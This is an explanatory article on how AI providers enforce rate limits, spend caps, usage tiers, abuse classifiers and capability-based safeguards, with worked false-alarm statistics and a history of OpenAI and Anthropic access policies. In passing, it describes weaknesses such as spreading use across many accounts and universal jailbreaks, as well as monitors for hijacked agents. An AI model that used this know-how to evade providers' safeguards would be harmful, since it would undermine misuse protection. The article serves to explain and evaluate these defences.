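# Rate limits, abuse detection and throttling in deployed AI services

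## What rate limits, abuse classifiers and throttles do

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Some customers type into a chat window, while others are businesses whose software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), often on behalf of thousands of their own users. The AI companies control this access in several ways. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send, or how much text they can use, in a set period. An abuse classifier automatically checks requests and responses for likely misuse. Throttling slows or reduces a customer's use without ending access, as a ban would.

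### The path of one request

For example, a firm might run a homework app for chemistry students on a model it rents from an AI company. When a student types a question, the app sends it to the company with a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The company looks up the account's usage tier, the level of limits it has assigned to the firm based on payment, history or standing. It checks the spend cap, the most it will charge the firm in a set period, usually a month. Then it checks the rate limit. If the firm has no allowance left at that moment, the company rejects the request without running the model.

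A request that gets through reaches the classifier and the model, which companies arrange in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then rereads it with each batch of the answer as the model generates it. A single flag cuts off the rest of the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies only the classification of inputs to Google's model. Both teams use probes, very small classifiers that work from the model's internal activity. The model computes that activity anyway to answer, so running a probe on every request adds almost no computation.

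A rate limit counts requests regardless of their content, so sixty questions about balancing equations use up as much of the limit as sixty attempts to get a recipe for nerve gas. An abuse classifier classifies requests by their content.

### Capacity, cost and misuse

Limits serve three purposes, some better than others. The simplest is sharing capacity. Servers can handle only so much at once, and OpenAI warns that one customer who sends too many requests could slow the service for everyone else. A limit for this purpose has to work over seconds and minutes, and it doesn't depend on who the customer is or what they intend.

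Monthly spend caps limit the bill that a program stuck in a loop overnight, or a thief with a stolen key, can run up before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists preventing accidental overspending as one reason for having limits. Once an organisation reaches the spend cap for its tier, its requests fail until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the cap sooner. Customers can also set a lower cap.

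On their own, rate limits are least effective against misuse. They do stop OpenAI's example of abuse, a flood of requests meant to overload the service. They also slow schemes that need volume, such as mass-produced spam, but they don't stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer. Both companies also apply their limits to the organisation rather than to each user, so all the chemistry students share one allowance and a single heavy abuser among them may not stand out. OpenAI therefore advises firms to cap each of their own users by the day, week or month, and to cut off or manually review anyone who goes over.

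### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers used for internet traffic long before large language models existed. A "token" in this algorithm is a permit to send something. Companies also measure text in tokens, but those are the pieces, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Calling the permits "units" avoids confusing the two.

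Each customer has a notional bucket that holds at most B units and refills at r units per second. If a request needs one unit and the bucket holds at least one, the server removes that unit and lets the request through. Otherwise it rejects the request and leaves the level unchanged. The server needs to store only two numbers per customer, the level L and the time of the last update. When a request arrives s seconds after that update, the server sets the level to the smaller of L + rs and B, then decides whether to let the request through.

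In any stretch of t seconds, a customer can use at most B + rt units, because the bucket starts with at most B, gains at most rt, and never drops below zero. The same bound appears in an internet standard, *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997).

Suppose the limit is 60 requests a minute, so that r is one per second. The company still has to choose B, and the choice changes what the customer experiences:

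| | Bucket of 60 | Bucket of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 requests at once, after a quiet minute | all 60 pass | 1 passes, 59 fail |
| Most that can pass in one minute | 120 | 61 |
| Most that can pass in one hour | 3,660 | 3,601 |

A customer with the large bucket can double the advertised rate for a minute by saving up unused requests. The small bucket in effect limits the customer to one request per second, and Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute this way. Over an hour, the two buckets allow nearly the same number of requests. Bucket size therefore matters a good deal for protecting machines from sudden bursts, but it hardly restrains a patient abuser, whose total depends on the refill rate r.

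Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses fixed windows instead. It counts requests over periods of typically one or ten seconds, so a customer with a limit of 600 a minute can get errors after more than ten requests in one second, even if the customer sends none for the rest of the minute. For text, Microsoft keeps a running count that resets each minute. A known weakness of such resets is that a customer can use a full allowance just before one and another just after, sending two minutes' worth of text within a couple of seconds, which a continuously refilling bucket would prevent.

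The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* covers two further properties that matter for AI services. First, a token bucket caps each customer's use without redistributing unused capacity, so when one customer is idle the others get no more than before. Second, if N senders are each limited to B + rt, together they can send up to N times that amount. A person with fifty accounts can therefore send fifty times as much as a person with one, even though every account obeys the same rule.

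### What counts as use

Generating a long report takes much more computation than generating one word, so companies count tokens of text as well as requests. OpenAI's limits include requests and tokens per minute and per day, images per minute and, for some models, minutes of audio. Reaching any one of these limits blocks further requests. In OpenAI's example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each exhaust a limit of 20 requests a minute, although they use only 2,000 of the 150,000 tokens available.

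Anthropic sets separate limits for input tokens and output tokens. Output costs more to produce because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but needs a separate pass through the network for each token of its answer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. Many of these models each have a single quota that covers both input and output. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, one output token from a Claude model uses up 5, 10 or 15 tokens of that quota, depending on the version. At the fivefold rate, a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output uses 1,500 tokens of the quota, but the customer is billed for 1,100.

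Companies don't know in advance how long an answer will be, and they differ in how they count output toward a quota. AWS reserves the customer's requested maximum length and returns whatever the answer didn't need. In its worked example, a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum of 32,000 output tokens reserves 36,000 tokens at the start but uses only 9,000. A customer who sets needlessly high maximums can hit the limit with most of the quota unused. Anthropic counts output only as the model produces it, so a high maximum doesn't use up extra quota. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes another part of Bedrock that has separate input and output quotas, where an answer stops partway if the output quota runs out.

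Cached input also complicates the limits. Many applications send the same long document or instructions with every request, and the company can store the processed version and reuse it. Anthropic stopped counting these cache reads against the input limit for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and its current limits exclude them by default, though writing text into the cache still counts. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of input coming from the cache, a customer can send 10 million tokens a minute. The limit now restricts computing work rather than the amount of text a customer can send, which suits the purpose of sharing capacity but makes the figure less informative about misuse.

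### What a customer learns from a 429 error

A request that exceeds a limit usually comes back with the number 429. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined this code, "Too Many Requests", as one of the standard replies that web servers give. The reply may include a Retry-After line with the number of seconds to wait. The standard deliberately leaves open how a server identifies a user and how it counts requests, which is one reason the same number covers several situations. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* and OpenAI's documentation separate the main ones as follows:

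| Reply | Company | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 with a waiting time | Anthropic | The customer has hit its own rate limit | Wait, then retry |
| 429 without a waiting time | Anthropic | In one case, the organisation has reached its tier's monthly spend cap | Wait for next month or get a higher cap |
| 529 | Anthropic | The service as a whole is overloaded | Retry later |
| 429 marked "slow_down" | OpenAI | Traffic rose too quickly | Reduce it, then build up gradually |
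| 503 | OpenAI | The model is overloaded | Retry later |

A customer within every published limit can still get a "slow_down" error, because the error depends on how fast traffic is growing. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that above 1 million input tokens a minute, traffic should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer needs about an hour and a half to go from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute.

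Microsoft also returns 429 errors when its own capacity runs short. Its pay-as-you-go customers share a pool of machines, and when demand nears capacity, Microsoft temporarily lowers a customer's effective limit, typically for a few hours. This is throttling in the strict sense, because the customer keeps access but gets less of it. Microsoft reports that many customers misread these errors and ask for a bigger quota, which does not help. They could identify the cause from the error response, which includes the limit currently in effect.

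Retrying a failed request immediately tends to make things worse, because OpenAI and Microsoft both count failed requests towards the limit. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the customer's software waits briefly before retrying, doubles the wait after each failure, and adds a small random delay so that thousands of programs do not all retry at the same instant.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

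An abuse classifier gives each request a score, and the company acts on requests that score above a threshold it chooses. A harmless request that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful request that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite, so the company needs a better classifier to reduce both.

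The trade-off gets worse the more harmless and harmful requests resemble each other. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful prompts in that field look very much like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. They set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the share of harmless-looking traffic they were willing to refuse, at 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifier withstood attack. Both methods involve a judgement about how many harmless users the company will inconvenience for each harmful request it stops.

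### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check runs only on the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are true |
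|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Before any check, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the classifier's catch rate divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. That is strong evidence, but harmful requests are so rare that the odds are still only about 1 to 105. The second check multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, which brings them close to even.

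An error rate of 0.1% is not overly pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system silently on a month of live Claude traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 flags, including both true and false positives.

Published measurements show the same effect even when misuse is far more common than one in 100,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless activity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it still gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The calculated share of alerts that were true fell to 0.4% when attacks made up 0.1% of cases.

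The second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers this problem in automated security testing, shows that the two multipliers combine in full when the checks err independently. If the second check repeats every mistake of the first, its multiplier falls to 1, and the 10,000 false alarms in the illustration would remain 10,000. The paper describes two differently worded prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency".

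Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is a reason to pair them. Two-stage systems of this sort are now in use. Because the study measured agreement on attempted attacks, it suggests that one check will catch some attacks the other misses. It is weaker evidence that one check will clear harmless users the other has wrongly flagged.

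### Judging a request and judging an account

A flag can justify refusing a request without justifying a ban on the account. If the company refuses a flagged request, the harmless student loses an answer and rewords the question, but if it bans the account, the student loses the service, and possibly so does everyone else who uses the app. In the illustration, a company that banned accounts on the first flag would be acting on about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one. Even after an independent second check, it would be wrong slightly more often than right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions, counts a monitor as informative only if at least 70% of its flags are correct. It calls that threshold lenient, but the two checks together fall well short of it.

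Account-level detection looks for misuse in the pattern of an account's activity over time, or across linked accounts. Several flags are better evidence than one, but a simple count misleads because heavy users collect more false flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a person who sends ten harmless requests has a 1% chance of at least one flag, while a customer who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Requiring three flags cuts the heavy user's chance to about 8%, but banning accounts on that basis would still ban many customers by mistake.

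Those percentages also depend on false flags being random, which they aren't. In the study of hijacked agents, three of the detectors flagged harmless activity more often when it resembled an attack. A chemistry student or a security engineer will therefore be flagged more often than a poet, and the tenth flag on such an account may add little evidence beyond the first. Anyone deciding on a ban needs another kind of evidence, such as a human review of the conversations.

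OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a graded response to users who may be breaking its rules. In the mildest step, the company delays the answer while it runs more checks, then releases it or stops the request. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule. Checks on an account last longer than checks on a request. Users can report a mistaken block, but OpenAI warns that a report does not immediately lift account-wide checks.

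When the customer is a business, the provider also has to decide whom to hold responsible. OpenAI's *safety best practices* recommends that firms send a safety identifier with each request. This is a scrambled version of the user's name or email address, which lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may then suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. If the firm sends no identifiers, the suspension may cover the entire organisation. The most severe measure against a single user is a complete block on their identifier, which OpenAI reserves for violations it has identified with high confidence. This caution is justified because OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

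## From approved applications to limits set by payment history, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its text-generating model, in June 2020. OpenAI staff decided case by case who could use the model and for what, rather than sorting customers into tiers by payment.

### GPT-3 and the review of every application

GPT-3 started as a private beta, and developers had to join a waiting list for an invitation. Flowrite, a start-up that used GPT-3 to write emails, described a simple application form that asked mainly about the intended use. It also cited a ZDNet report that tens of thousands of people had applied by late August. Invited developers could experiment, but they needed a second approval to launch a product. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a developers' guide to GPT-3, OpenAI treated any application with more than five users as launched, even if they all worked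 at the same company. Developers who launched without approval risked losing their API key immediately and possibly their account permanently.

OpenAI named the uses it would cut off, including harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Disinformation had been one of its key worries about GPT-2, the previous model. OpenAI said it was selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it partly because a developer can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded.

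OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially easy to misuse. Approving an app that lets anyone generate long texts from any prompt means approving whatever its users think of. Reviewers therefore asked how open-ended and how risky an application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. Developers also stated on the *Pre-Launch Review Request* form how many tokens they wanted and how much text a user could enter. They had to send a short video of the application that showed at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days.

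The caps depended on the type of product, and developers quoted and complained about some of them on OpenAI's forum. *Content Completer requirements library* cited a maximum output of 30 tokens, roughly a sentence, for tools that finish a user's text, and pointed to a company whose tool produced about 100. *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted a maximum input of 150 tokens for summarisers. Its author asked whether this applied to the whole text or to each request, and came away thinking that a 600-token text split over four requests might be acceptable. In that case, the cap would have limited the size of each request but not the total amount of text a user could summarise.

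By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 and generating 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI said in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it still reviewed every application and required developers to add their own safeguards, such as rate limits, user verification or human oversight. Its content filter labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI set it cautiously, accepting more false positives.

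OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). It said that models that were better at following instructions, a content filter, monitoring, and the review of applications before launch had made this possible, but it gave no figures for how well any of these worked. More people could now experiment, but they still needed approval to launch a product. OpenAI also banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

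### The misuse that OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its coding model. It also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which it hadn't expected at all or hadn't expected to be so common.

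OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because past influence campaigns relied on people writing long misleading articles, but in a pilot study the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which spread misleading material or make it look popular, were the greater danger. It had already banned tweet and Instagram post generators in February 2021, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI also found that rate limits intended to curb spam helped honest customers control their spending.

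OpenAI's experience shows that the early predictions were too narrow, but it does not show that influence campaigns were rare. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a careful influence campaign is harder to notice than a crude advert for fake medicine. In 2021, it said that tens of thousands of developers were using its models, but it did not give a breakdown by type of the hundreds of actors it stopped.

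### A classifier trained on live traffic

Later in 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service for developers. It is a small GPT model that gives each text eight scores. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three are for the worst forms of these: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

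The classifier was hard to train mainly because some kinds of harmful text were rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so a person labelling 10,000 random prompts would find about four of the first and two of the second. The team used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. People labelled a mix of texts from live traffic, some chosen at random, some because they scored high, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In a comparison over three rounds, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen only at random.

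Where real examples were too scarce, the team used GPT-3 to write some. An early version of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, so the team also wrote sentence templates to correct this bias. They filled in the same insulting sentence once with a group of people and once with an object such as a blanket, so that the classifier had to learn from the whole sentence instead of reacting to one word.

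The table shows how much each kind of training data helped the classifier on live traffic. The score summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful texts the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Hate | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
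| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.326 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.453 | 0.621 |

Public data was nearly useless for detecting self-harm content, and most of the improvement came from labelled live traffic. A company that already had many customers therefore had an advantage in building the next classifier, which helps explain why OpenAI's monitoring could improve as access widened.

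The comparison with Perspective, an established tool for scoring online comments, gave more mixed results. On a public test set labelled by OpenAI's definitions, the new classifier scored higher in every category that both tools covered, for example 0.737 to 0.520 on violence. On data from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, the classifier scored lower on four of five measures. Markov and colleagues attributed much of this to whose definitions the labels followed.

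The paper also reports that the classifier handled misspellings and deliberately disguised words poorly, and that only about 5% of its training texts were not in English. The classifier still tended to give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay", so some of its false positives affected the people the hate category was meant to protect. The eight scores cover only some of the misuse OpenAI had reported. Racist role-play falls under hate, for example, but an advert for fake medicine fits none of the categories.

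Rarity also makes flags less reliable after training. At the error rates in the earlier illustration (95% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged), only about one in seven flags for hateful threats would be correct.

### From prior approval to monitoring

On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. Under its *App Registration*, they could launch as soon as they submitted a description and a short video, provided they followed OpenAI's policies and sent an identifier for each end user. Two weeks later, OpenAI dropped registration too and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

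TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* presented the change as new in March 2023. A spokesperson said OpenAI made it because the company had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. TechCrunch added that automation would reduce the load on staff and let OpenAI take on more customers at a time when it was under pressure to make a profit.

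The high approval rate is limited evidence for the change because it doesn't count people whom the review discouraged from applying. A better argument is that reviewers judged what the spokesperson called an "app idea in concept" and couldn't know what the app's users would later type, whereas monitoring examines actual traffic. However, monitoring usually finds a harmful application only after it has begun to operate.

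### Usage tiers in late 2026

Without a review of each application, the companies needed another way to decide how much a new customer could use. OpenAI turned to payments. In *What is prepaid billing?*, OpenAI calls its levels "trust tiers" and says they depend on usage and payment history. Its current thresholds are as follows.

| OpenAI tier | Total credit purchases | Monthly usage cap | Tokens a minute: Astra, Sol and Terra | Tokens a minute: Luna |
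|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None, but only in supported countries | $100 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4 million | 10 million |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40 million | 180 million |

An organisation moves up a tier automatically when its purchases reach the next threshold. A higher tier does not give access to every model, because OpenAI decides model access separately.

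OpenAI's old thresholds were stricter. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, listed five tiers, the top one requiring $1,000 of spending. A contributor to the forum thread *Using limit / monthy limit* wrote that the second tier also required more than $50 in payments, with the latest made more than seven days after the first. OpenAI now lists no waiting period, and $500 in purchases gives 40 million tokens a minute, the same limit the $1,000 tier had for GPT-5.

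The size of a limit depends on more than how much the provider trusts its customers, so limits can also rise without any change in the customers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute.

Anthropic has three standard tiers, which in ascending order are Start, Build and Scale. (OpenAI also has a Build tier, but it is the lowest paid one.) Anthropic assigns tiers automatically by usage history and account standing, and doesn't list purchase thresholds. New organisations may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. These limits rise automatically as the organisation builds a history. The largest customers can negotiate Custom limits with no monthly spend cap. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current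 ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*.

### Lower token limits for Claude Fable

Anthropic allows far fewer tokens per minute for Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, than for Opus 5.5. The limit on requests is the same for both.

| Anthropic tier | Monthly spend cap | Requests a minute, either model | Input tokens a minute: Fable 5.2 | Input tokens a minute: Opus 5.5 | Output tokens a minute: Fable 5.2 | Output tokens a minute: Opus 5.5 |
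|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 | 2 million | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 5 million | 300,000 | 1 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million | 10 million | 800,000 | 2 million |

The Fable limit is a quarter of the Opus limit at Start, 30% at Build and 40% at Scale. A Start customer sending uncached documents of 100,000 tokens can submit five a minute to Fable 5.2 and twenty to Opus 5.5. The gap matters much less for short questions. The older Fable 5 and 5.1 share a separate allowance of the same size, so a customer who also uses them can double the total.

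In its documentation of these limits, Anthropic gives only general reasons for having them and doesn't connect any to Fable in particular. The figures therefore can't show whether misuse, capacity or price accounts for the gap. OpenAI, by contrast, gives Astra, its strongest line, the same limits as Sol and Terra.

For anyone who uses a model heavily all month, the spend cap matters more than any of these rates. Thirty days of continuous use at the Start limit for Opus 5.5 would come to 86.4 billion input tokens, which would fit within the $500 cap only if a million tokens cost less than 0.6 cents. For comparison, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model cost about $60 per million tokens.

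### Payment history as a sign of trust

Requiring payment for each new account hurts schemes that go through accounts quickly and earn little from each. A spammer who loses an account every day has to pay for a new one each time. A waiting period, such as OpenAI's former seven days, gives the company time to collect evidence before the customer gets higher limits.

Payment is much weaker evidence of intent. Reaching a threshold lowers the odds that a customer is an attacker only if honest customers are more likely than attackers to reach it. If they are twice as likely, the odds halve. Neither company gives such figures when it explains its tiers. The ratio probably differs by type of abuse, since $500 is a serious expense for a small-time spammer but not for a government or a company trying to copy a competitor's model.

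OpenAI's spending thresholds are also low relative to the usage they unlock. After $500 in purchases, a customer may use up to $200,000 worth a month. The $500 buys credit for the models, so an attacker who meant to use that much anyway pays nothing extra for the status. OpenAI does limit how much credit an account can hold at one time, which may slow a newcomer down. Splitting usage across accounts is cheaper still. Forty Build accounts cost $200 and together have the same token limit for Astra as one Grow account, which is one reason networks of false accounts are a problem. Someone who steals a customer's key also gets that customer's tier.

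Limits based on payment history also wrongly restrict honest people who can't pay. The harm to a single user is small at current limits, because a $5 payment unlocks a million tokens a minute, more than anyone could read. The harm is larger for a small charity that runs a health advice service for thousands of people and reaches its monthly cap of $500. A well-funded fraudster can buy a higher cap, while the charity has to find the money or persuade someone to make an exception.

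Anthropic's criteria are harder to meet through payment alone, because account standing can also reflect conduct. But customers can't check how Anthropic weighs the two, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its tiers measure trust any better.

### The users behind a business customer

A tier describes the paying organisation, and the provider may know nothing about the people who use that organisation's app. Verification may not help, because the identity checks OpenAI introduced for organisations in spring 2025 verified the organisation and not its individual users, as an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out.

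The safety identifier, a scrambled code that the firm sends for each of its users, is meant to fill this gap. OpenAI says it replaced an earlier field that served the same purpose. In 2022, firms had to send identifiers if they wanted to launch an application without waiting for approval. OpenAI now recommends them for products with individual users but does not require them.

An identifier's usefulness depends on how the firm assigns it. If an app is open to visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests that the firm assign a code to each session, so the same person can look new on every visit. Firms also have to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new email address would normally produce a new code. Someone who moves to a different firm's app may get a different code there, with nothing to connect the two.

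Firms that send no user identifiers risk losing access themselves. When an organisation repeatedly sends requests to GPT-5 that OpenAI's classifier rates as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The firm has to find the person responsible before that deadline, perhaps among thousands of users.

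Privacy arrangements also limit what a provider can see. OpenAI introduced a 30-day retention period for API data in March 2023, with stricter options for some customers. It has less history to examine for customers whose data it has agreed not to store. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may block individual suspicious requests from these customers in addition to restricting accounts.

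Some requests pass through two businesses before they reach the model. Vercel, for example, runs a gateway through which other firms' apps can reach models from several companies. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how an app can pass a code for each user through the gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Users are hardest for OpenAI to see when a customer gives third parties direct access to its models. Since 20 November 2026, four years after it stopped reviewing every application, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for services that do this. Ordinary apps that use a model for their features are exempt.

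### Rate limiting as a tool of governance

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI models in use, including rate limits. Rate limiting got the highest of four readiness ratings because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer it commercially. That rating means only that the technology is in use, so Ansari separately judged how well each method holds up against adversaries in twelve cases. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the business that deploys it, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it.

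| Method | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiting | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Filtering outputs and restricting capabilities | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Rate limiting is never rated inadequate, mainly because it does not apply to half the cases. Where it does apply, it is rated partial more often than adequate. Ansari concludes that the favourable readiness ratings across all twenty methods hold only against users of low to medium capability and when the deploying business cooperates. No method is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari's list of threats from users includes queries spread over many false identities, which weaken any limit that counts each account's queries separately.

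These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements of attacks. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the twenty methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two, but did not check the ratings of how well the methods work against adversaries. The assessment concerns models served by large commercial providers. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, no provider can count their requests. OpenAI made this argument in 2020 for keeping GPT-3 behind an API.

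## Safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities, from 2025

Until 2025, the main protection against the worst kinds of misuse was that the models weren't good enough to be much help. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, even without safeguards. OpenAI expected this to change soon. Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had begun basing the strictness of a model's safeguards on what the model could help someone do. They also kept their usage tiers, but a good payment record doesn't prevent a customer from asking for help with a weapon.

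### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model for signs of that ability and, if it finds them, must put the safeguards in place before release.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concerns a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it by giving significant help to people with a basic scientific education who want to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic calls the matching set of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk:

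| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Critical | For example, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | For example, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |

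OpenAI approximates what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses and giving it the best available tools. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, recommends whether to treat the model as having crossed a threshold, and judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comfortably below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could no longer determine that the model was far enough below it, and it requires the stricter safeguards in that case too.

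OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. In February 2026, it announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it would treat this coding model as High for cybersecurity. The next month, it extended the cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

### What the companies switched on

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High in cybersecurity |
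|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Classifiers check inputs and outputs, at first only for biological weapons | A topic classifier passes cybersecurity content to a reasoning model, which checks prompts, tool use and answers |
| Monitoring | Slower, more accurate classifiers review traffic afterwards, and outside firms search forums and black markets for jailbreaks | Staff investigate signs of advanced attackers |
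| Accounts | No new ban rules among the listed measures | Strikes build up over time and can lead to expert review, warnings, restrictions or bans |
| Access | Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some classifiers | Users must log in, and those who often do high-risk work must verify their identity |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because it assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to pursue a weapon project (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). A single answer wouldn't get them very far. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker if a little help turns out to be enough.

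OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards depend more on the account, because the company often can't tell from one request whether a defender or a criminal sent it. OpenAI also found that it could best assess the most serious hacking as a campaign, which can become visible in an account's history as it develops. When a request looks risky but not plainly malicious, OpenAI may fall back to a less capable model. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety* that it expected these measures to affect a very small share of traffic.

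The biological safeguards came first, and later safeguards followed their pattern. *Exstill* (2026) describes the same pair of checks running on all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models. The reasoning model in that pair determines whether OpenAI can show an answer. The account-wide checks described earlier also cover biological requests.

### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers. In 2022, OpenAI's moderation team had struggled to find enough real examples of rare harms. Genuine requests for help with nerve agents are even rarer, and Anthropic's researchers solved this problem by generating examples.

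They began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one, because without it the classifier tends to block the whole subject.

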